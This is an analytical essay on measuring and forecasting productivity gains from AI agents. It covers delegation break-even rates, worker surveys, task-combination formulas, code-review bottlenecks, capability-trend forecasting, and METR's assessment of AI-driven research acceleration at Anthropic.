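GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times as fast as a professional, but one try made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Under the formula, the break-even rate is about 28%, because the draft and the review together take 28% of the time needed to do the work by hand. The table is consistent with this, since repeated tries increase the losses from GPT-4o, which is below that rate, and the gains from the other three models, which are above it. Cost savings were somewhat larger, with GPT-5 reducing costs by a factor of 1.18 after one try and 1.63 after repeated tries.

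These models are old, but the same calculation also gives a limit on how much newer ones could help. Unless reviewing also became quicker, an equally fast model with an 80% success rate would make the professional 2.1 times as fast, and one that always succeeded would make them 3.6 times as fast.

The assumption that professionals redo every failure from scratch is probably too harsh. Other experts who reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost to a human's most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of these results as bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only those and used the rest, GPT-5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast after one try, although some of the work would be worse than their own.

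Two other assumptions overstate the gain. The calculation includes no time for instructing the model, because GDPval's tasks come with a complete brief. If writing that brief took the professional 45 minutes, the gain from one try with GPT-5 would disappear. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of such mistakes.

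Measured times would be better than these assumptions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses records of experts doing the 220 public GDPval tasks with and without AI. The times with AI include prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting. These are the parts of c and of the repair time that had to be guessed or omitted in the 2025 calculation.

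Surveys from 2026 suggest that checking is a growing burden, at least in programming. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 38% relied on automated tests to review agents' code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found that most participants believed they spent less time on development overall, while their work shifted towards verification. Some had become less cautious over time, which saves time whether or not the code has improved.

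*Vibe Coding* (2026) cites the software company Faros AI's activity data on 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual gains. Review time may have started from a small base, so the growth rates alone don't show that the extra reviewing cancels the gains.

### Time saved and value gained

The delegation formula compares two ways of doing the same task, but people with agents also take on tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. In May 2026, METR (2026) distinguished three measures of AI's benefit:

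- the speed-up on old tasks, the ones a person would do without AI
- the speed-up on new tasks, the ones she chooses once she has AI
- the gain in value, how much more her work is worth

METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code, so she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day. With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 33%. Her new tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed-up of 50%. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises by 41%.

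The gain in value lies between the two speed-ups if people divide their time well, know where AI helps, and would double the value of their work by doing twice as much of everything. The speed-up on old tasks understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that now takes less time. The speed-up on new tasks overstates the gain because it counts time that people would never have spent on those tasks without AI.

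The overstatement can be enormous. Suppose the researcher's agent builds her a dashboard in one hour of her time. By hand it would have taken her 40 hours, so she never built one, because it was worth only two hours to her. The agent sped up the task fortyfold, but she gained one hour, not 39. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call these "Cadillac tasks" and show that they can inflate the estimated gain without limit. They suspect that such tasks partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic statistics show only modest growth.

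This affects self-reports, because people estimating their speed-up probably think of the work they now do with AI. They may also misjudge the time saved on that work, as participants did in METR's first trial. Someone who thinks only of her old duties would make the opposite mistake, leaving out useful work that AI has made possible.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The median estimate of value for March 2025 was 1.3 times, although METR's trial measured a slowdown among different people at about that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a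 tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Records of agent sessions avoid some of these memory errors, but not the problem of new tasks. In another study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff had used Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results. Its estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. Staff who estimated their own speed-ups gave lower figures, so self-reports aren't always the highest estimate.

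METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the staff's gain in productivity, because some of the work wouldn't have been done without AI. In one person's sample, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI gives the same reason for treating its estimates of time saved by Codex users as an upper limit. The sessions also leave out work done without an agent. A researcher who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, and then spends four hours in meetings, gets through 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day. That makes her 2.5 times as fast overall, or less if some of the code wasn't worth writing.

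## From faster tasks to more output

An agent may not raise output in proportion to the hours it saves. Suppose the uneven agent saves the invented researcher 80% of her hours on monitoring, 60% on analysis and 25% on infrastructure code, after counting the time she spends instructing it and checking and repairing its work. Her 100 hours of work would then take 37, with 10 for monitoring, 12 for analysis and 15 for infrastructure code. In 100 hours, she could do 2.7 times as much of the same work. Infrastructure code would rise from 20% of her time to about 40%.

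The figure of 2.7 is based on the assumption that she needs the three kinds of work in fixed proportions. If extra monitoring can partly make up for a lack of code, she gains more. If a fault at any step ruins the whole experiment, she may gain very little. Estimates for a company or a country also depend on an assumption about how tasks combine, so people who agree about every task can still disagree widely about the total.

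### Adding up shares and savings

The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements,

gain in total output ≈ sum(share of cost × saving)

If the agent saved only 8%, 6% and 2.5%, the theorem would give 0.5 × 8% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 6.3%. Counting the remaining hours gives 6.7%, so the approximation is good. With savings of 80%, 60% and 25% it gives 63%, far below the 170% that the remaining hours imply. For large savings, economists use logarithms instead:

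ln(total speed-up) = sum(share of cost × ln(speed-up of the task))

The agent makes monitoring 5 times as fast, analysis 2.5 times and infrastructure code 1.33 times, which gives a total of 3.1. This version assumes that each kind of work keeps its share of her time however fast it becomes. She would still spend half her hours on monitoring and do five times as much of it, but write only a third more code. The formula also breaks down in extreme cases. An agent that monitored instantly would make her output infinite, even if she still wrote all the code by hand.

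Amdahl's law doesn't have that problem. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in the 1960s to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors when part of the work can't be split among them.

total speed-up = 1/sum(share of time/speed-up of the task)

This calculation gave 2.7. The part of the work that speeds up least limits the total speed-up. If she still writes all the infrastructure code herself, her speed-up can't exceed 1/0.2, or fivefold, even if everything else takes no time. With the agent's present savings on monitoring and analysis, the work would take 42 hours, a speed-up of 2.4.

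### How easily one kind of work replaces another

A more general formula has a setting for how well the kinds of work replace each other, the elasticity of substitution σ:

total speed-up = [sum(share × speed-up^ρ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The kinds of work are complements when σ is below 1, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others, and substitutes when σ is above 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem. The formula assumes that the researcher's hours stay split 50/30/20. If she can move them to wherever they add the most, σ − 1 replaces ρ.

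| Elasticity | Speed-up if her hours stay at 50/30/20 | Speed-up if she moves her hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.70 |
| 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.70 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.26 | 3.32 |

At an elasticity of 0 with fixed hours, she has five times as much monitoring but only a third more infrastructure code, and the code determines how many experiments she finishes. Moving hours into code doubles her output. The elasticity matters much less when she can move hours, so an employer who leaves everyone's schedule unchanged can turn a mild bottleneck into a severe one. The table also shows that Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0 if she can move hours and 0.5 if she can't.

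The rules give different results only when the savings are large. If each saving were a tenth as large, every entry in the table except the 1.33 would be about 1.07.

### Steps that must all succeed

So far, a failure has cost the researcher only the hours needed to put it right. In some work, one failure spoils everything. The economist Michael Kremer described such production in 1993 with a model named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of the steps multiply:

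output = value of a perfect product × q1 × q2 × … × qn

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

Suppose one job requires the agent to monitor an experiment, analyse it and write infrastructure code, and its chances of success at these steps are 80%, 60% and 25%. If the steps are independent, it completes the job 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 12% of the time. If the researcher has to redo a failed job from the beginning, the agent saves her 12 of every 100 hours, minus the time she spends checking its work. If she can check after each step and redo only the one that failed, it saves her 63 hours, again minus checking time. So which rule fits depends largely on whether someone can find faults between the steps.

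Multiplying success rates also changes which improvement helps most. Raising monitoring from 80% to 100% adds 10 points to her weighted average, and raising infrastructure code from 25% to 45% adds only 4. But for the three-step job, the infrastructure code improvement helps more, raising success from 12% to nearly 22%, while perfect monitoring raises it only to 15%.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the rest and does them better. In a hypothetical case, she has three equal tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes one, she can spend 1.5 times as long on each of the others, which multiplies output by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 if the machine does its task as well as she did. Output still rises if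 the machine does that task only 45% as well.

For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices which add up each task's exposure to automation overstate how many workers AI will displace. The remaining human tasks become more valuable, and workers' income can rise until those are automated too. But this argument assumes that extra time improves the quality of the work, and another week won't help a researcher who doesn't know how to fix her cluster.

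### Estimates for the American economy

Acemoglu (2025) applied Hulten's theorem to the whole economy in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them, using existing estimates for both. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66% over ten years.

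*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this estimate leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity. For example, even a mild improvement in research productivity could double the growth rate of productivity overall. This doesn't show that the sum over existing tasks is wrong, but it is a strong reason not to treat 0.66% as AI's whole effect, because that sum can't include products that nobody has invented yet.

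In November 2025, Anthropic used essentially the same rule and got a figure more than fifteen times as large, about 1.1% a year. The difference comes from the inputs. Anthropic had Claude estimate, for 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted the logarithm of each speed-up by the task's share of an occupation's time and the occupation's share of American wages. It counted tasks missing from the sample as unchanged.

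Anthropic calculates that if the whole economy adopted the AI of 2025 within ten years, labour productivity (output per hour worked) would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent growth. Total factor productivity would grow by an extra 1.1% a year. Anthropic calls this an illustration of current usage patterns, not a prediction, because it ignores both better models and slow or uneven adoption.

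Claude's time estimates are the obvious weak point, and Anthropic has a check on its estimates of task length but not on the savings. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length nearly as well as developers' own estimates did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), although Claude saw only a title and a description. A conversation doesn't show how long the user later spent verifying or rewriting the answer. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 26% and 14%, and in METR's first trial tasks took longer with AI.

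Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from customers whose software uses Claude through its programming interface (API). It tested one correction for failed tasks and another for bottlenecks within each occupation. The table shows the extra growth in labour productivity, in percentage points a year.

| Assumptions | Claude.ai | API |
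|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Savings multiplied by success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks complement each other (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both corrections | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks replace each other (elasticity 1.5), no success correction | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic's correction for failures reduces the estimated time savings less than the delegation formula does. Suppose Claude cuts a 60-minute task to 12 minutes, with a success rate of two thirds. Anthropic multiplies the logarithm of the speed-up by two thirds, which gives an adjusted time of about 21 minutes. Under the delegation formula, a user who redoes every failure by hand needs 12 + 20 = 32 minutes on average. Anthropic justifies its correction by arguing that people may use AI only for the parts of a task where it works, so they don't lose the whole attempt. That is plausible when a user corrects course during a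 conversation, but less so for an automated API request.

The bottleneck correction removes the assumption that extra work of one kind can fully make up for a shortage of another. A teacher who prepares lessons faster with AI still spends as long in the classroom. Anthropic's formula keeps the original time shares, so at an elasticity of 0.5 it is Amdahl's law applied to each occupation. The two corrections overlap, because once slow tasks hold back an occupation, it matters less whether the fast ones become five times as fast or only three. For Claude.ai, correcting for success rates removes 0.6 points and correcting for bottlenecks removes 0.9, but making both corrections removes only 1.0.

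Even the lowest figures may be too high, because Anthropic still uses Hulten's theorem to combine occupations. If programmers work faster but have to wait for lawyers who don't, the calculation doesn't count the delay.

The choice of which tasks to count has a larger effect than either correction. An 80% time saving is a fivefold speed-up, whose natural logarithm is 1.6. A total gain of 0.18 over ten years therefore equals a fivefold speed-up on about 11% of the economy's work and none on the rest. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, because this threshold reproduced its earlier estimate of 1.8% a year. Counting every task with at least 15 appearances would have raised the estimate to about 5% a year. The stricter threshold is more sensible, because a few conversations about a task are weak evidence of whether AI speeds up most instances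 of it. But the 1.8% figure still depends on a judgement about coverage as much as on measured productivity.

### Commits, releases and users

Each stage of software production leaves records, so researchers can check how much of an early gain reaches the final stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer in the same weeks one year earlier, when AI use was less common.

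The comparison covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to accept changes into the main version, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table shows output with all three generations of tools, relative to output without them.

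| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. With each generation of tools, releases rose much less than the amount of code written. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

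Demirer and colleagues explain these results with a chain of constant-elasticity formulas rather than Hulten's theorem, which would fit only if writing code were a small part of the cost of a release. Each stage in the chain combines the previous stage's output with more human or AI effort. An elasticity of about 0.25 fits best, which means extra code is a poor substitute for review and planning. The model also implies that a modest tool near the end of the chain can raise output more than a powerful one at the start. In the data, output falls sharply between pull requests and projects, which is where Demirer and colleagues assume AI stops contributing.

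With complements, even infinitely fast automation of some stages gives a limited gain:

maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the weight of the automated part. If the agent did all the researcher's work except infrastructure code, θ would be 0.8. With σ = 0.5 the limit is fivefold, as in Amdahl's law, but with σ = 0.25 it is only 1.7. The formula holds human effort at the other stages fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification. If the researcher could put all her freed hours into code, the limit at the same elasticity would be about 8.5.

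Other factors could explain part of the gap between code and releases. Developers release software rarely, and the study follows them for about 30 weeks after adoption, so some of the extra code may not have reached users yet. Each release might also contain more than before, which a count of releases wouldn't show. Some of the extra code may be worth little, since AI tools can write many lines where a person would write few. The release figures also cover only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, which was about one in eight of those who adopted GitHub's independent agent.

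Adoption wasn't random either. Someone may start using an agent because she is about to begin a busy project, which would inflate all the measured gains. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

They also looked at apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users.

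No rule for combining production tasks can explain that last result, because the apps were built. They may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. Demand could also be the limit, since people have only so many hours to use apps. In that case, better review or faster releases wouldn't increase total use.

Counts of software can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that Python software packages created after ChatGPT's launch had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 for packages from 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. A steady trend like this can distort a simple count of new apps, but it largely cancels out in the comparison of GitHub developers because it affected the matched developers too.

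### Code review at one company

A company that tries to double its output can quickly find its bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double their monthly completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

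The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% increase. Some of that increase occurred across the whole company, whether or not people used AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the study compared each developer with her own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. The main estimate is a 46% increase in pull requests. Most of it came from an effect that grew as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that builds up over time.

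The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in company projects created since 2022 and an uncertain 12% in older ones.

The extra work piled up in review. The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

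Careful human review behaved much as Amdahl's law would suggest. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so the number of these reviews grew only about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had required written comments on the same share of changes as before, and reviewers had commented on no more changes than they did, volume could have grown only about 1.7-fold. It grew faster because managers and engineers let other changes through with less human attention.

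Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on the value of the code, which He and colleagues couldn't measure. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they wouldn't reveal features that customers don't want, or code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. The case shows that a firm can get past a review bottleneck, but not how much more useful output it produced.

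### Redesigning the work

These limits all assume that work stays organised as it is now. Anthropic points out that the largest gains from electricity and computers came from reorganising production, not from doing old tasks faster. Some software firms have gone further in reorganising work than the one in the study. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It contrasts this with the view that people must stay accountable at every step, and warns that shallow or skipped review can let problems accumulate.

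A less drastic redesign is to check less often. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that group neighbouring steps into chains that AI carries out from start to finish. As evidence, they find that AI tends to do adjacent steps, and that people use it less in jobs where the steps suited to AI are scattered.

A hypothetical example shows why small improvements in an agent can suddenly make such a change worthwhile. A job has three one-hour steps, and each check takes 20 minutes, whether it covers one step or the finished job. If a check finds an error, the user redoes only one step if she has been checking each step separately, but all three if she checks only at the end.

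| Success at each step | Success of the whole chain | Her time, checking each step | Her time, checking only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 96 minutes | 108 minutes |
| 95% | 86% | 69 minutes | 46 minutes |

At 80%, keeping all three checks is faster for her, but above about 86% it is faster to drop two of them. If the agent improved from 80% to 95%, her time would fall from 96 minutes to 69 with all three checks, or to 46 if she dropped two. A forecast that assumed she would keep all three would miss nearly half of the time saved.

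The redesign works only if the final check catches the faults and no step is much weaker than the rest. The researcher's agent would complete both monitoring and analysis 48% of the time, but adding infrastructure code to the chain would cut that to 12%. She would do better to keep writing the code herself, or to design experiments that need less of it. If she halved the time her experiments require for coding, from 20 of the original 100 hours to 10, the maximum gain from automating everything else would rise from fivefold to tenfold, even if the agent did not improve.

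## Forecasting methods and where they disagree

The hypothetical researcher can plan changes to her work only if she knows roughly when her agent will write infrastructure code reliably. Forecasters have several methods for estimating when such an improvement will happen. In each, they take some measurements and apply a rule about how those measurements will change.

| Method | Input | Rule | Output |
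|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon trend | Time horizons and release dates of past models | Horizons double at a constant interval | Length of task agents can do at a future date |
| Index conversion | A model's capability index | A fixed number of index points per doubling | Horizon of a model that nobody has timed |
| Success rates by kind of task | Success rates at two or more dates | Constant growth on a log-odds scale | Future success rate at each kind of task |
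| Research pace | Index values of one company's models | Recent growth divided by earlier growth | How much faster the company improves its models |
| Expert judgement | Any of the above, plus opinion | Weights that the forecaster chooses | Probability of a milestone by a given date |

### One average or three success rates

A success rate can't rise by ten points a year forever, because it can't exceed 100%. Forecasters therefore usually extrapolate its log-odds, or logit, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). A success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of about 1, and 95% about 2.9. Suppose the researcher's uneven agent gains one logit a year at every kind of work.

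A forecaster who knows only the 63% average would add one logit a year and predict that the average reaches 95% after 2.4 years. One who projects the three success rates separately, then weights them by hours of work, would predict 2.8 years. Success on infrastructure code reaches 95% only after 4.0 years. When the weighted average reaches 95%, the agent still fails at 15% of infrastructure code, and these failures account for more than 60% of all the hours of work it fails at.

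The 2.4-year estimate is too short because an average of several S-shaped curves rises more slowly than each of them. A more careful forecaster could measure how fast the average itself grows. It rises from 63% to 79% in the first year, a gain of 0.82 logits. Extending that rate gives 3.0 years, which is slightly too long. Both methods give tolerable estimates for the average as long as every kind of work improves equally fast.

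They do much worse when it doesn't. In the last column of the next table, monitoring gains 1.2 logits a year, analysis 1.0 and infrastructure code 0.5. The average gain, weighted by her hours, is still one logit a year.

| Years until 95% success | Equal growth | Unequal growth |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Analysis | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Infrastructure code | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Weighted average | 2.8 | 4.5 |

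The gap between the first and last kinds of work to reach 95% grows from 2.5 years to 6.8. The average now takes 4.5 years to reach 95%, but extrapolating from its first year of growth would predict 3.4. Early progress comes mostly from the kinds of work that improve fastest, and once those are near 100%, further progress depends on the slowest kind.

### Extending a horizon or an index

The horizon trend needs only two numbers. If h₀ is today's 50% horizon and d is the doubling time, the horizon after time t is

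h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's commentary on METR's January 2026 update, estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings above that, so agents would reach it in spring 2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and at the faster pace agents would reach a working month in August 2027 if they started from 5 hours and in July 2026 if they started from 66. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds roughly three and a half doublings, or another year at the faster pace and two at the slower one.

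The same commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute spending only while it is a small share of the total. METR's old chart can't show whether growth has slowed, because its tasks became too easy for the leading models in the spring.

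A trend in software tasks also doesn't show when AI will be able to do other kinds of work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at benchmark scores in 2013 might have forecast speech recognition for 2015, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

Index conversion gets around the shortage of long tasks. As Naam relays it, about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with each doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had timed:

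h(C) = h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5)

Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, so at five points per doubling, a model ten points above it should have a horizon of about 16 hours. If the true figure were four or six points per doubling, the horizon would be 23 or 13 hours. These estimates are close enough to be useful, but at 30 points the same uncertainty gives predicted growth of anywhere from 32-fold to 181-fold. The conversion also assumes that points gained in any subject lengthen the software horizon equally, so a model that gained ten points mostly through mathematics would get the same predicted horizon as one that gained them through coding.

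Naam's main objection is that horizons on actual work are far shorter than these predictions, which challenges their level more than the method. He concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If internal horizons doubled every four months, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would mean a 20-month delay. The gap matters much more if horizons on actual work also grow more slowly, as he argues they do at 80% success.

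### The MIT survey of workers

Success rates from many kinds of work would be the best input for the researcher's forecast, and the research group MIT FutureTech has collected the broadest set so far. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates increase gradually on short and long tasks together.

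The researchers began with the O*NET catalogue of American jobs and had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected up to two examples of each task, with all the necessary information in the prompt, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, with instructions to use no more than 700 words. Workers with experience of the job then gave more than 60,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, of how a manager would see the answers. A rating of 7 means that the answer is minimally sufficient without edits, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better than an average worker's.

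Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were superior. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded at over 70% of such tasks. Among the 22 job families, legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%, although the survey covered only the parts of those jobs that involve text.

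Mertens and colleagues found that task length had little effect on success. A tenfold increase in length lowered success from 60% to about 53%, and roughly half of the job families showed no clear relation between the two. When the researchers analysed METR's data in the same way, the same increase lowered success from 60% to 34%, a slope four times as steep. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed that slope. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could explain the difference only if the median error were a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. Mertens and colleagues think it more likely that METR's tasks, which mostly have one right answer, behave differently from open-ended work.

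Because the curve is flat, with success hardly depending on task length, a small gain in success greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart, but this figure makes progress look more impressive than it is. With METR's slope, the same yearly gain in success would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues make the same point and prefer to measure progress by the success rates themselves.

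If those rates keep growing as they did, by 2030 the best models will complete most tasks in the survey with success rates of 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality, 85% to 96% at average-worker quality, and 78% to 91% at superior quality. Mertens and colleagues call this projection an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving at the same pace. It also depends on the shape of the curve near 100%, where they have little data, although a second formula gave similar results.

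In the MIT data, the rise from 60% to just over 70% is roughly 0.4 logits a year. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, or 1.8 logits a year. Success on the researcher's infrastructure code would reach 95% in a little over two years at OpenAI's rate and in ten years at MIT's. Some of OpenAI's rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, and OpenAI's data cover 2026, after the MIT data end. The choice between these two data sets affects the researcher's forecast far more than the choice of curve.

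Newer models improved by about the same amount, in log-odds, on short and long tasks and in most job families. This is the best available evidence for equal growth rates. However, larger models outperformed smaller ones released at the same time mainly on short tasks.

Equal growth would make an uneven profile look more even without changing where the agent is weakest. The odds that the researcher's agent fails at infrastructure code are 12 times the odds that it fails at monitoring. After four years of equal growth, it would fail at 5% of infrastructure code tasks and 0.5% of monitoring tasks, and the ratio of the odds would still be 12. The success rates would look similar, at 95% and 99.5%, but most of the failures would still be in infrastructure code.

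The survey also can't rule out sudden change for a particular worker. If each task went overnight from certain failure to certain success, but on a different date from the others, the average over thousands of tasks would still rise smoothly, even though each worker would see one task after another change abruptly. To distinguish gradual from sudden change in individual tasks, Mertens and colleagues would need repeated attempts at the same tasks by successive models.

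The sample excludes physical work and tasks that require a model to open files, use software or go back and forth with other people. It tests models that answer a prompt, not agents, so it would largely omit the researcher's monitoring and infrastructure code. Workers judged answers by reading them, so they couldn't detect a fault that appears after a week on a cluster. Even if written answers reach the projected 97%, progress on the rest of her job could be much slower.

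### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster AI research would change all of these forecasts by shortening every doubling time. METR looked for such a speedup inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithms, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

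The main measurement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

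The estimate depends partly on a few models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

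METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If METR means 80% of the extra pace, then without AI the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

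The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that Anthropic's spending and other inputs grew faster too, and that this appears to explain much of the acceleration. As Naam relays their analysis, it leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Ruling out training compute doesn't answer them, because researchers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops this point with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

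software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute stayed on its old trend, AI would have to make research labour 3.2 times as productive to roughly double the pace (3.2^0.55 is about 1.9). If research compute instead grew in the same proportion as labour, each would need to rise only 1.9-fold, and labour would account for 55% of the combined effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

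Part of this dispute is about what should count as AI's contribution. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy them more compute. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction between direct and indirect effects still matters for forecasting, because a limit on money or chips would stop compute from growing even if AI kept improving.

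Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length may instead explain why Anthropic's scores began to rise roughly twice as fast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores sped up by about as much in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Anthropic may have taken the same step a year later. If so, growth should stay at its new rate, whereas METR's explanation, feedback from AI, allows it to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Another year of index scores would help to decide between the two explanations.

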